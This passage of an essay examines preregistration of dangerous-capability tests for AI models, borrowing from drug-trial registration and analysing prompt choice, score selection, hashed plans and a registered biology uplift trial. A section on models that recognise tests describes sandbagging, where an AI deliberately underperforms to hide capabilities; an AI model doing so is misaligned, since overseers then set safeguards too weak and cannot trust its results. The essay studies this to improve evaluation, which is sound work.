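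McCaslin and colleagues also want each report to predict how much the model's performance might improve with better elicitation over the next three to six months, or over the next 12 to 24 months if the public can download the model. For full credit, the developer must estimate when one of its models might reach an important threshold. The report is public and dated, so the developer in effect registers that prediction before it tests its next model.

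### The prompts left open

The AI Security Institute's plan gives guidelines for finding prompts, tools and settings, but doesn't fix the final ones in advance. This is reasonable, because a prompt that works well on one model may work badly on another, and testers can't find the best one until they have the model. But it leaves open one of the choices that most affect the score.

The size of the problem depends partly on luck. Suppose a test has 60 questions and a threshold of 80%, like OpenAI's test of laboratory know-how, and that a model would average exactly 80% with any sensible prompt. The standard deviation of its score is

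$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times0.2}{60}} \approx 0.052$$

or about 5 percentage points. If testers try five prompts and the results are independent, the lowest score will average about 74% and the highest about 86%. A developer could choose either after the fact and describe the prompt accurately. (In practice, using the same questions each time would make the scores more alike and narrow this gap.)

Testers can remove the effect of luck by choosing the prompt on some questions and reporting the score on others, as the Institute already does. *Best Practice*, a July 2026 guide to automated tests from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, gives more detailed advice. The network's members are nine countries, including Britain and the United States, and the European Union. The guide suggests that testers set aside two to five questions for first experiments,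 use 70–80% of the total for tuning the prompts and settings, and keep the remaining 20–30% for the final score, without looking at those questions while tuning.

Using some questions to choose the prompt leaves fewer for the final test, which makes the final score less precise. If only 15 of 60 questions are left, a score of 80% has a 95% margin of error of about 20 points, twice as wide as with all 60. Developers therefore need longer tests if they want both a fair choice of prompt and a precise result.

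Splitting the questions also doesn't stop a developer from choosing a weak prompt, which would do badly on the final questions too. A plan could prevent this by fixing the rule for choosing a prompt instead of the prompt itself. For instance, it could commit the testers to whichever prompt scores highest on the tuning questions. The testers might still not search hard enough to find a good prompt, so the plan would also have to state how much time and computing power they will use.

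The same approach could apply to the model snapshots that developers test during training. Carro and colleagues suggest specifying in advance which tests will track progress and which will judge the finished model.

### Who holds the plan

A plan for testing a model's knowledge of biological weapons may contain information that the public should not read, as well as test questions that have to stay private. This need for secrecy is the main practical difference from ClinicalTrials.gov, where anyone can read a sponsor's entry.

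Vaccaro and colleagues propose that government institutes keep the plans in controlled-access repositories. Independent experts would review the methods before anyone collected data, and legitimate auditors could read the plan later. Vaccaro and colleagues also want uplift studies, which compare people with and without the model, to add a third condition in which the model works alone. If the model does as well alone as a person does with its help, the person may be doing little more than passing on its answers.

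Review would matter here because a public register that only stored what developers sent would not stop a badly designed study, including one designed to find no uplift. A reviewer could object that 50 people per group is too few to detect a fivefold uplift, or that participants without the model should at least have a search engine. Vaccaro and colleagues also want researchers to specify in advance the conditions most likely to make the model dangerous, such as training for its users, extra software tools and more computing power.

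Carro and colleagues leave more to the evaluator. The registered plan can be public, or the evaluator can share it with a review board or another secure third party. The procedure has six phases:

1. Define the purpose of the evaluation and what would count as success.
2. Choose the tests and specify the analysis.
3. Write the project plan and, at step 3.2, register it.
4. Collect the data, starting with a pilot.
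5. Carry out the planned analysis and check anything unexpected.
6. Draw conclusions and, at step 6.4, add the final report to the registration and explain every departure from the plan.

Evaluators may depart from the registered plan if they explain the changes. Carro and colleagues argue that registration therefore leaves room for exploration, and only lets readers see which parts of a result the evaluator planned and which came later.

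Preregistering a plan privately is useful only if the developer can't choose whether to reveal it. Suppose a developer filed ten plans with ten different thresholds in a private repository. After seeing the score, it could publish the plan that made the model look safest, with a genuine date from before the test. A government institute that received all ten plans would notice, but a repository that only timestamped each file would not detect this.

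An evaluator can also run a test first and register the plan afterwards. Carro and colleagues think reviewer feedback discourages this, because if a reviewer asks for even a small change to the plan, an evaluator who has already finished the test must repeat it or admit what happened. This deterrent should work well for an uplift study that took months and needed hundreds of people, but less well for an automated test that a developer could repeat in a few days. To detect that a test was run before its plan was registered, an auditor would need the logs showing when the developer first ran it.

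None of these proposals would require developers to register every test they run. They mainly address changes to the endpoint or the analysis, and do much less about unpublished results. A developer could register five tests, follow each plan exactly, and run a sixth without telling anyone. Medicine had the same gap when sponsors could choose which trials to register.

### When a light test should lead to a harder one

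Evaluators also have to decide when an early result is worrying enough to justify further testing. The AI Security Institute starts with automated tests, and a concerning or surprising result leads to more intensive ones, which may include expert red-teaming and an uplift study. If the plan doesn't define "concerning", a tester short of time can decide that a borderline score doesn't qualify. If the automated tests miss a danger, the more intensive ones never happen. The Institute considers it an open question how well results from its less intensive tests predict those from its more intensive ones.

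Vaccaro and colleagues suggest a more formal trigger, because a large uplift study can take months and developers release models faster than that. They would use results from earlier studies to estimate how uplift depends on scores in cheap automated tests:

$$U \sim \beta_1 BM_1 + \beta_2 BM_2 + \cdots + \beta_n BM_n$$

Here $U$ is the uplift ratio, each $BM$ is a model's score on one automated test, and each $\beta$ is a weight estimated from past data. When a new model appears, evaluators put its scores into the formula. They run a new human study if the predicted uplift exceeds a level they chose beforehand. Otherwise, they run one only as an occasional spot check.

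The trigger would be easy to register, but the formula needs data that hardly exist. Estimating weights for ten automated tests requires uplift results from more than ten models, preferably many more, measured in a similar way. Vaccaro and colleagues themselves say that existing uplift studies are too small, often lack control groups and use methods too different to compare. A formula based on those studies could give precise but badly wrong predictions, and would be least reliable for a new model that scored higher than any in the data.

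### Saving time and preventing bias

The AI Security Institute adopted preregistration mainly to save time. It often gets a model shortly before release, so preparing the tests and draft report in advance lets its staff start at once and still have their work checked. Its stated aims are to agree on what the report will look like, reduce the work left for the testing period and give reviewers enough time, but they don't include preventing a biased interpretation.

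That makes sense for a government body that doesn't sell the model. The Institute's practice is a useful precedent because it shows that evaluators can plan dangerous capability tests in detail before they have the model. It is a weaker precedent for public accountability, because outsiders can't compare the Institute's reports with plans they have never seen.

McCaslin and colleagues are more concerned with bias. They want to stop developers from changing their standards after seeing the results, for example by deciding that a test was never important once a model does too well on it. Carro and colleagues compare AI developers' incentives to report good results with those of drug companies, and warn that such incentives led people in medicine to suppress or play down side effects and evidence that drugs didn't work.

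Carro and colleagues make medicine's registration rules sound stricter than they are. They write that most jurisdictions require researchers to register a trial's methods and analysis plan and get regulators' approval beforehand, but few initial entries on ClinicalTrials.gov include a full analysis plan. They also describe registration as effective, although the evidence from drug trials is mixed.

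PREP-Eval would require more than the American trial register does, because evaluators would have to specify their analysis in phase 2, before registering the plan in phase 3. The economics experiments that Brodeur and colleagues studied give some reason to think that specifying the analysis in advance is the important part of preregistration.

PREP-Eval has not had a comparable test. Carro and colleagues illustrate it with six cases, five based on existing studies and one hypothetical. In one, they apply all six phases to an earlier attempt to find prompts that made GPT-3, an old OpenAI model, produce false statements. The cases show that the template fits different kinds of evaluation and exposes details that a published study left out, but they can't show whether registering a plan beforehand would have changed what the researchers reported.

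Carro and colleagues designed the procedure mainly for small and medium-sized teams. They doubt that it covers everything a large company does to test a frontier model, and they deliberately leave out how results should determine release. They also say it is poorly suited to uplift studies and to evaluations with very short deadlines. The Institute's experience suggests that evaluators can get around the deadline problem by finishing the plan before the model is available. That works for tests that evaluators repeat on each new model, but less well when a new capability requires a new test.

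### What official guidance asks for

Official guidance supports planning in advance more clearly than it supports registration. The International Network calls preregistration "best practice" in the list of terms in its guide, and defines it as documenting, reviewing and approving the experiments and draft reports before setting up the model. The definition closely follows the AI Security Institute's description of its own work, and doesn't mention a third party or a dated copy. The main text of the guide contains no request for evaluators to preregister.

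The guide asks evaluators to define what they are measuring before they start, and to record every setting they tried, what they changed and why. It also asks them to label their logs so that others can distinguish trial runs from the final test. An auditor who received those records could reconstruct many of the choices behind a score. However, the guide does not cover how to interpret results, so it doesn't help evaluators decide in advance which score should count as dangerous.

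In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published AI 800-2, a draft guide to automated tests, and took comments until the end of March. NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes the draft's three parts: setting objectives and choosing tests, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. The announcement doesn't mention preregistration, and an evaluator could follow all three steps in order without showing anyone else the plan. The guidance is voluntary and leaves other kinds of evaluation for later documents.

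### What developers have reported

Reed and colleagues used STREAM to check the spring 2025 model reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. None gave concrete conditions that would have falsified the developer's conclusions about what its model could do. All three therefore fell short of the basic requirement, even setting registration aside.

The reports did better on other points. For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one report fully or partly met the criterion. No report met the other seven, which included giving a sample question and fully describing the elicitation. Developers seem to have found it easier to report how they built and scored a test than to say what result would have changed their minds.

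Two people independently assessed most of the tests, the team met to settle disagreements, and each company could comment on the findings. But some criteria require judgement, and all three assessors had helped write STREAM. The reports were also published before STREAM, so the findings show what developers chose to disclose without it, not whether they have since adopted it.

The three reports were probably better than average. Reed and colleagues picked them partly because they were unusually detailed. Some other companies had published nothing about their chemical and biological tests, or too little to assess.

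Carro and colleagues looked at several newer reports, including those for Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, both from late 2025. They found very little explanation of why developers had chosen particular tests, and nothing that would let readers tell whether the developers had run other tests and left them out. This was an informal observation, without the scoring that Reed and colleagues used, but it suggests that selective reporting remained hard to detect.

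OpenAI's September 2026 report on GPT-6 Astra comes closer to meeting STREAM's criteria. It gives a numerical threshold for each of the four tests at the Critical level in biology. But the thresholds are only indicative, so a reader can't tell whether crossing one would have changed the verdict or whether the model would have had to cross all four.

If OpenAI had given a dated copy of the thresholds to an outside body before testing, readers would not have to take its word that it set them in advance. A dated copy would be especially useful for the new biology tests, because OpenAI expects to revise their thresholds. A revision may well be justified, but a developer that raises a threshold just after a model crosses it should have to explain why.

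### What the law requires

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to regulating how developers design their tests. Developers that sign it must use state-of-the-art evaluations suited to the risk in question and draw on independent sources of information when designing them, as Carro and colleagues explain. The International Network adds that an evaluation's results must follow from the test (internal validity), apply outside the laboratory (external validity) and come out the same way when someone repeats the work (reproducibility).

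A registered plan could help a developer show some of this, but requiring a test to be reproducible doesn't require the developer to register it. Someone could repeat a badly chosen test and get the same misleading score. Two members of the PREP-Eval team work at the European Commission's AI Office, but they wrote in a personal capacity, so their involvement may not reflect official interest in registration.

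Neither California's frontier model law nor New York's similar RAISE Act appears to require developers to register a test plan before testing. A developer could decide how to interpret its results the night before release and still meet California's deadline for publishing a model report.

Drug trial registration spread after journal editors refused to publish unregistered trials. AI developers publish their own model reports, so no editor can reject them. Carro and colleagues suggest that governments, regulators or publication venues could adopt their procedure, but do not specify who would run the register. For now, the European Commission could ask for a developer's test plans under its power to demand documents. If the developer had kept no dated plan, the Commission would have to work out from internal records what the company had intended before it saw the scores.

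## What a preregistered danger test would contain

A dated plan would help the Commission only if it were specific. A developer that filed only the sentence "we will test the model's knowledge of virology" could still choose the prompt, the number of attempts and the passing score after seeing the results.

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) provides a detailed template of what to settle in advance in a neighbouring field, behavioural experiments in which AI models take the place of human volunteers, for example in economic games. To show how much results can depend on choices that articles rarely mention, Vaccaro ran 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, the tendency to guess a higher number after seeing a high one. The versions differed in the model, the wording, the questions and the treatment of outliers, and a researcher could have defended any of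 them. In some versions the models showed a stronger effect than people usually do, while in others they showed no effect or the opposite one.

### One registration, line by line

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model can give a novice the laboratory advice a specialist would give. Before testing, it files the plan below, which is invented, including the numbers. Vaccaro mentions trial registers as a forerunner but does not trace each field of the template to them, so the last column gives the nearest equivalent in a trial register.

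| Line | What the developer writes | Nearest equivalent in a drug trial |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Checkpoint 14, in a version that hardly ever refuses. We will retest any later checkpoint before releasing it | The exact drug |
| Threat model | A few people with at most a science degree and about $15,000 try to make a known pathogen and get stuck on laboratory technique | The disease and the patients |
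| Test items | 140 unpublished questions about failed experiments, 40 for tuning and 100 for the final score | The endpoint |
| Elicitation budget | Web search. Two people spend three weeks trying 20 prompts on the tuning questions, and we use the best | The dose |
| Number of runs | Ten runs of the final 100 questions. We report every score, and the average decides | The number of patients |
| Scoring | One point for a fully correct answer. A refusal counts as correct. We repeat a question only if the software fails | Rules for classifying events and handling dropouts |
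| Rule-out threshold | An average below 55%. Specialists average 60%, which is our level of concern | The analysis plan |
| What follows | Below 55%, ordinary safeguards. From 55% to 69%, strict safeguards and an uplift study. At 70% or more, no release until the study is finished | None in the register; the regulator decides later |
| Pilot work | We tried six prompts on our previous model, and its best score was 48% | None required in the register |
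| Deviations | We date every change and report the result with and without it | Protocol amendments and the register's history of edits |
| Sealed copy | A government AI institute holds the plan and questions | The public register |
| Declaration | Nobody has run the final 100 questions on this model | Registration before the first patient joins |

The first line names a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved at one point in its training. Vaccaro asks for exact versions because a company can change a model without changing its name. If our developer tested one checkpoint and released a later one, the reassuring score would be for a different model from the one released. McCaslin and colleagues would accept an estimate of how much the two differ, which takes less work than retesting but is easier to get wrong.

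By stating a threat model in advance, the developer commits to treating its questions as relevant. If the score is unexpectedly high, the developer can't then decide that the test was about the wrong kind of attacker. Vaccaro's template has no line for a threat model, since a behavioural experiment doesn't need an attacker. I adapted this line from an example by McCaslin and colleagues.

Vaccaro's template requires the complete wording of every prompt, which our developer doesn't have yet. But it lets researchers register a rule for a later choice, such as switching to harder questions if the models get more than 90% right in a pilot. Our developer registers its rule for choosing the prompt, then files the exact wording before anyone runs the final 100.

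The scoring rule can decide the result. Suppose the model refuses 20 of the 100 questions and answers 48 of the other 80 correctly. It scores 48% if refusals count as wrong, 60% if the developer leaves them out, and 68% if they count as correct. Only the first rule would clear the model, and a developer could choose its rule after the test and still describe it accurately in its report. Vaccaro therefore asks researchers to say in advance whether they will exclude refusals, retry them or put them in a separate category. If an AI model grades the answers, the plan should also specify the grader's version and instructions.

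Drug trial registers have no field for what will be done in response to the result. Under our plan, we will conclude from a low score that the model lacks the capability, and do more research after a high one. This follows McCaslin and colleagues, who treat a low score on an easy test as strong evidence that a model lacks a capability, but a high score as only weak evidence that it has one. A model might explain a technique well without enabling a novice to carry it out.

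The line on pilot work deals with an obvious way to cheat, which is to try many prompts and then register the one that gave the desired answer. Vaccaro doesn't consider it misconduct to try fifteen prompts before registering one, but thinks readers should know. A dishonest developer could lie here and in the final declaration, but would risk being caught later through its own logs.

### How ten attempts can hide a dangerous model

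The line on the number of runs prevents a simpler trick. Suppose the model's true score is 60%, the level of concern, meaning that it would correctly answer 60% of all questions of this kind. Assume for now that it has the same 60% chance on every question, independently of the others. The developer clears the model if it gets 54 or fewer of the 100 questions right. In a single run, the probability of this false reassurance is

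$$P(X \le 54) = \sum_{k=0}^{54}\binom{100}{k}\,0.6^{k}\,0.4^{100-k} \approx 0.131$$

or about 13%. If the developer runs the test ten times and reports only the lowest score, it needs just one lucky run. By the same formula as for multiple endpoints, the probability becomes

$$1-(1-0.131)^{10} \approx 0.75$$

So the developer can make a dangerous model look safe three times out of four without falsifying anything. The table compares this with other ways of using the ten scores and with a safer model whose true score is 50%.

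| Score that decides | Dangerous model cleared, threshold 55% | Dangerous model cleared, threshold 50% | Safer model cleared, threshold 55% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 13% | 1.7% | 82% |
| Lowest of ten | 75% | 16% | over 99.9% |
| Highest of ten | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 13% |
| Average of ten | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | over 99.9% |

Lowering the threshold to 50% helps a good deal, but a developer that reports its lowest score would still clear the dangerous model about one time in six. The stricter threshold would also fail the safer model more often, clearing it in only 46% of single runs, compared with 82% before.

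A developer that reports the highest score will almost never clear the dangerous model. It will seldom clear the safer one either, so it would often add safeguards or run an uplift study unnecessarily. The average distinguishes the two models well, so our plan uses it. McCaslin and colleagues expect the average and the maximum to be the most informative figures in most cases, because even one dangerous answer can matter.

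The figures for ten runs assume that the runs are independent, as they would be if each used 100 new questions, but the developer uses the same 100 every time. If the model gave identical answers in every run, all ten scores would be equal, and picking the lowest would not help the developer. The chance of false reassurance from the lowest score is therefore between 13% and 75%, depending on how much the answers vary between runs.

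Reusing the same questions in every run also makes the average less reliable than it appears in the table. Averaging evens out chance variation in the model's answers, but not in the developer's choice of questions. If the dangerous model answered identically in every run, the average would still clear it 13% of the time. To reduce this risk, a developer needs more questions, and 1,000 different ones would bring it below 0.1% even in a single run.

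Vaccaro argues that low cost makes registration more necessary, because researchers can keep trying until something works. This is in reply to Horton and colleagues, who doubt the benefit of registering an experiment that costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. The lowest-of-ten calculation supports Vaccaro. Publishing the code would not solve the problem, because others could repeat the reported run but would not learn about the other nine.

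### Fixing a plan without publishing it

Our developer can't publish its questions, because the next model might learn the answers from them. It can still commit to its plan by depositing a copy with a government AI institute, which records the date and publicly confirms that it has the plan. The public has to trust the institute, and the developer has to trust it with sensitive material.

A *cryptographic hash* requires less trust. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string, which is 64 characters long for the widely used SHA-256. The same file always produces the same string, but changing a single comma produces a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from its string, or to find a second file with the same string.

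The developer publishes the string before the test and the plan after it. Anyone can then run the plan through the same function and check that the strings match. If the developer had raised its threshold from 55% to 65% after publishing the string, the strings would not match.

If outsiders knew everything in the file except the threshold, they could try every number from 1 to 100 until the hash matched the published one. The developer can prevent this by adding a long random code to the file and revealing it later with the plan. It can also split the plan into two files and publish a hash of each, so that the public can check the threshold and the number of runs while only the institute opens the file with the questions.

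But a matching hash proves only that the file hasn't changed since the developer published the string, and the date has to come from the place of publication. A developer could still post strings for several plans and open only the most convenient one. The hash also doesn't show that the plan was any good or that the developer hadn't already run the test, and it doesn't force the developer to open the file after an embarrassing result.

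Some of these gaps would close if every developer had to post its hashes in one public, numbered list and eventually reveal the plan behind each hash, at least to the institute. An institute that holds the plans can do more, because it can count and read them. It would be sensible to use both methods, since the hashes would also let outsiders check that nobody had altered the institute's copies.

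### A registered trial in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a registered uplift study that took eight weeks and needed a laboratory. It is hardly possible to repeat such a study and choose the lowest score, so registration mainly protects against changes to the endpoint and the analysis.

The trial took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. It enrolled 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. About half could use the internet but not AI. The rest could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions. Everyone worked without a teacher and with harmless materials on five tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence.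 The primary endpoint was completing the three core tasks of growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

An independent statistician assigned participants to groups using random numbers that NIST, the US standards agency, publishes at regular intervals. The registration specified in advance which of these numbers the statistician would use, so nobody could redraw the groups until they looked convenient. (A developer could choose its final test questions from a larger pool in the same way.) The staff who measured the participants' samples did not know which group each sample came from.

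Hong and colleagues registered the trial on AsPredicted, a website for dated study plans, before participants began. They registered the detailed analysis plan later, after the trial had started but before they learned who was in which group. In between, they had made several changes:

- They replaced the planned statistical test with Fisher's exact test, because so few people had completed the core tasks that the original test was unsuitable.
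- After the laboratory work ended, they lowered the amount of virus that counted as success to a fifth of the original figure. They explained that participants had received too little of one material to reach it.
- On the second day, they relaxed the accuracy that participants needed in a warm-up task before moving on.
- They reduced the amount of DNA required in another task before anyone had submitted a sample.

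The change to the virus threshold matters most because it affected the primary endpoint. A team that knew each group's results could have picked whichever threshold gave the answer it wanted. Hong and colleagues made the change while still blinded, so they could not have known which group it would help, and they disclosed it. Our imaginary plan would also have required them to report the result under the original threshold.

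The Frontier Model Forum, which represents AI companies, helped pay for the trial, along with Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation. Hong and colleagues say that the funders were consulted on parts of the design but had no authority over it. However, the Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. Staff at several AI companies, including the three whose models were tested, also helped with the design or operations. The companies were therefore involved in the trial, but had less control over it than a drug trial's sponsor usually has.

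### What the trial leaves open

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The risk ratio is 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62), so AI might have cut the success rate by three-quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half. The result excludes a fivefold uplift but would fail an equivalence test with a much smaller margin.

The trial was too small because the tasks were harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rate they saw without AI, they had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

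The trial's more quotable figure is an uplift of about 1.4 times, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. It comes from an analysis that Hong and colleagues chose after seeing the results. The analysis combines all five tasks to estimate AI's effect on a typical task of this kind, so it does not measure how many people could complete the whole sequence. The two intervals happen to have the same upper limit, which makes them easy to confuse.

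*Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, reports success rates of 5% and 7% and then a "best estimate" of between 0.69 and 2.4 times. That range also comes from the later analysis, though it does concern the three core tasks. It is narrower than the registered result, and someone who read only the summary could mistake it for the margin of error around the two percentages. The registration lets readers distinguish the later estimate from the registered result.

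The later analysis is still useful. It estimates about an 85% chance that AI helps with a typical task, and people with AI got further at almost every intermediate step. Of the people with AI, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of those without it. That difference narrowly missed significance among all participants (p = 0.059) but was significant among those who attended nearly every session. Hong and colleagues write in their discussion that AI improved performance on this task, which is a little stronger than the main analysis of success rates supports. A modest benefit seems more likely than none, but the trial can't establish its size.

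The study's results also apply to people who had eight weeks, a fully equipped laboratory and four hours of training in using AI. An attacker might have more time but would have to find the equipment. About 40% of the participants with AI never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped the model explain what had gone wrong.

### Trials and release schedules

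Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, drew lessons from it in a post for METR. The first is that such trials do not fit commercial release schedules. A developer usually has days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Four new frontier models came out during this trial, and participants received two of them partway through. A registration for a trial like this can set the rule for adding models, but it can't name every version in advance.

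Righetti proposes running large trials about twice a year, separately from releases. Developers would go on using quick tests for each model, and the trials would show how well those tests predict what people can do in a laboratory. The trial cost $1.9 million, which is within the range of what it costs to create a leading biology question set. Righetti thinks that skilled staff are harder to find than money, since four people had to work on the trial for more than a year. (The post also encourages readers to apply for jobs at Active Site, so its author has some interest in more trials.)

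Registering predictions also proved useful. Biology experts and skilled forecasters had predicted that 12% of participants would succeed without AI and 27% with it. Without that record, people could easily have claimed afterwards that everyone had expected a small effect. According to Righetti, several people lowered their estimates of the current risk after seeing the result.

Righetti also advises developers to think in advance about which trial results should lead them to use safeguards, and to build those safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because good ones take months to develop. Twice-yearly trials make sense only if a developer can still act on a worrying result. A company that runs a model on its own computers can tighten safeguards after such a result, and a few months of extra risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely. For a model that the public can download, the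 trial would have to take place before release.

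## Does the comparison between drug trials and AI tests hold?

The case for borrowing medicine's remedies rests on five claims:

1. When a product's maker pays for its tests, the reported results tend to favour the product.
2. Much of that bias comes from choices that the maker leaves open until it has seen the results.
3. Trial registration, results reporting and access to data narrowed those choices.
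4. AI developers have the same choices and a similar motive.
5. The remedies would carry over to AI at an acceptable cost.

If the first three claims are true, the fourth is mostly right, except that an AI model might recognise a test and hide what it can do, which no drug can. The fifth claim is right about filing test plans in advance, but it is weaker for thresholds that bind a developer regardless of what else it learns. No law yet requires developers to file a plan.

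### More choices than a drug company has

AI developers have at least as much freedom as drug companies. Gringras listed 29 choices open to a researcher in a single study of safety tests, and some of them matter a great deal. Letting a model answer in its own words, instead of picking from a list, changed its score on the same questions by about 5 to 20 percentage points. On a test of social bias, a model that scored 90% with the list could score 99% without it. (The two formats also needed different scoring methods, which may explain part of the gap.)

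These choices are easy to try out, whereas a drug company can't keep repeating a three-year trial until it gets the result it wants. Standard AI benchmarks are also easy to rerun, but Vaccaro points out that their questions and scoring are fixed. Many tests for dangerous capabilities are easy to rerun and have questions and scoring that can be changed.

A developer's motive is less clear than a drug sponsor's. A developer usually wants a low score, because a high one means more safeguards and perhaps a delay, but it might also gain from making its model look dangerous. A company that says its model can break into well-defended systems is also advertising to customers who want to find the flaws in their own. Alarming results could also help it argue for rules that smaller competitors can't afford. And a high rating may not delay a release for long. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days after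 rating it Critical, though with limits on its hacking abilities.

This is only a suspicion about motives, unsupported by anything like Oostrom's measurements of sponsorship bias. If it is right, a dated plan is more useful because, unlike readers of a company's drug trial, readers of a model report would not know which way to discount the result. A decision rule filed before the test makes it harder to exaggerate in either direction.

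### A product that keeps changing

A drug trial tests the same pill that patients will take. An AI model, however, changes during training, and after release users combine it with software the developer may never have tested.

The scaffold, the software around the model, can change test results substantially. One of the scaffolds that Gringras tested divided each task among several copies of the model. On a test of flattery, it lowered the share of non-flattering answers by 16.8 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6 and raised it by 18.8 points for Llama 4. A developer that tested only the bare model would have missed the change, and could not have predicted it from the other model's result.

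Fixing a single version and set-up in advance would therefore be rather arbitrary. Vaccaro suggests registering a set of models, prompts and settings, along with a rule for combining the results. For a danger test, the natural rule is to go by the most dangerous result, since an attacker will use whichever set-up works best.

Developers can't register software that doesn't exist yet. A rating based on today's tools may be wrong in six months even if the model hasn't changed, so it should have an expiry date. Drug trials also go out of date as medical care changes, but rarely that fast.

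### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a patient's heart in a drug trial, an AI model might recognize that a question is a test of its hacking ability and deliberately do badly, which researchers call *sandbagging*. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) warn in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that this could lead a developer to adopt safeguards that are too weak.

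Blinding doesn't solve this problem. A trial can hide the treatment from the patient because the patient doesn't need to know what it is, but a model has to read the question to answer it. Testers can make the test look more like ordinary use, though a capable model may still detect small differences.

They can also train the model on the task itself, so that its results better reflect what it can do. Barnett and Thiergart think this might work where people can supply good examples, such as known flaws in software. It would not work for abilities beyond human ability, because nobody has examples to train on.

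How much this matters depends on which danger is being tested for. To misuse a model, an attacker has to get useful help from it. If testers have better access than any attacker, including a version without safety training, and still can't get dangerous help from the model, attackers probably can't either. That argument fails if someone steals the model or the developer lets the public download it, because attackers can then do everything the testers did. It also fails if the danger is that the model will act on its own, since it could then use abilities no one has seen it use.

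Preregistration can't stop a model from distorting its own test results, because it restricts only what the testers do. It could even do some harm by making a worthless low score look rigorous. Testers can at least state in the plan when a low score won't count, for instance if the model's written reasoning mentions that it is probably in a test. That would catch only models that write this down. The objection still applies to models that might act on their own.

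### Searching for danger without a script

A drug trial is designed to answer one question, which the sponsor can write down years before the results are in. A team looking for dangerous capabilities often doesn't know what it will find, and its best ideas may come halfway through the work. Testers who have to follow a fixed plan may stop too early.

CyberSecEval 2, a test of whether models can find and exploit flaws in software, shows how much a better set-up can change the result. Barnett and Thiergart recount that GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the flaws known as buffer overflows. A later project, Naptime, gave the same model a new scaffold, and it exploited 71% in a single attempt and 100% when it could try several times. A team that had registered the original set-up and kept to it would have reported the 5% figure.

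Testers can depart from a registered plan if they report the change. Vaccaro adds that a surprising result is more convincing if researchers label it exploratory and then confirm it in a registered follow-up than if they claim to have predicted it.

Gringras did much of this in practice. The registered plan included questions meant to measure flattery, but they turned out to measure factual recall. Gringras added a proper flattery test in a dated addendum and kept the old questions as a comparison unrelated to safety. Later, an odd result with one scaffold suggested that the format of the questions might be responsible. Gringras designed a 4,400-run experiment to test this, fixed the design before collecting data and still labelled it exploratory. That experiment produced the finding about answer formats, one of the study's main results, so registration didn't prevent the discovery.

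Labels alone don't tell a developer what to do with an unplanned finding. A simple rule would be that such a finding can raise a model's risk rating but never lower it. If $R_{\text{planned}}$ is the rating that follows from the registered tests and $R_{\text{unplanned}}$ is the highest rating that any other finding supports, then

$$R_{\text{final}} = \max(R_{\text{planned}}, R_{\text{unplanned}})$$

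Suppose the registered tests put a model at High for hacking. If a tester then finds by accident that the model can break into a well-defended system unaided, the rating goes up to Critical. If the tester instead finds a new hacking test on which the model does badly, the rating stays at High.

Barnett and Thiergart do not propose this rule, but it fits their argument that a success proves an ability while a failure doesn't rule one out. Drug regulators already make a similar distinction between benefits and harms. A company is not supposed to win approval with an endpoint it picked after seeing the data, but regulators will act on a serious side effect that nobody planned to measure.

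The one-way rule has two drawbacks, and the smaller is false alarms. If each unplanned experiment has a 2% chance of wrongly suggesting a danger, and testers run 50 of them, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Requiring an independent repeat to confirm each result would cut that to about 2%. The repeat must use a different grader or a fresh copy of the software, because otherwise a bug could produce the same mistake twice. Testers should also be able to withdraw a finding that turns out to be an error, such as an attack that worked only because someone had left a defence switched off. These safeguards would also limit how far a developer could exaggerate a danger.

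A more serious problem is that the rule discourages unplanned experiments. If they can only make the rating worse, a developer that wants a low rating will run as few as possible. The plan would therefore have to set a minimum amount of open-ended searching, in hours of expert time and computing power, and outsiders with no stake in the rating should do some of it. Astra's first browser attack needed more than a day, and no one knows in general how long is enough.

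### Why developers might prefer judgement

Reed and colleagues acknowledge that developers may have good reasons to weigh all the evidence together instead of committing to fixed thresholds. The science of these tests is young, and experts can reasonably disagree about what a score means and how much weight it deserves. A threshold that seemed sensible when it was set may look wrong within months if someone finds that half the questions have easy shortcuts. For example, OpenAI had good reason to distrust Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, and a binding threshold could have forced it to act on that score anyway.

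Drug regulators can be stricter about endpoints because they have decades of experience with many of them, and some, such as heart attacks, are clearly harmful in themselves. Nobody has yet shown how a score of 80% on a test of laboratory know-how relates to the chance of a biological attack.

Reed and colleagues reply that developers could still publish in advance examples of results that would suggest a substantially higher risk than expected. These wouldn't bind developers, who could revise their interpretation as they learned more. McCaslin and colleagues' worry about shifting goalposts would remain, because a developer could still override its own criteria, but it would have to do so in public and give its reasons.

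Under a compromise based on the one-way rule, a developer could raise a rating above what its indicative results implied whenever it saw fit, but would need an outside reviewer's agreement to go below it. That would leave plenty of room for expert judgement while limiting its use as an excuse. The objection is therefore a good reason not to make thresholds binding, at least for now, but it doesn't justify failing to write down beforehand which results would be worrying.

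### Secret questions and short release cycles

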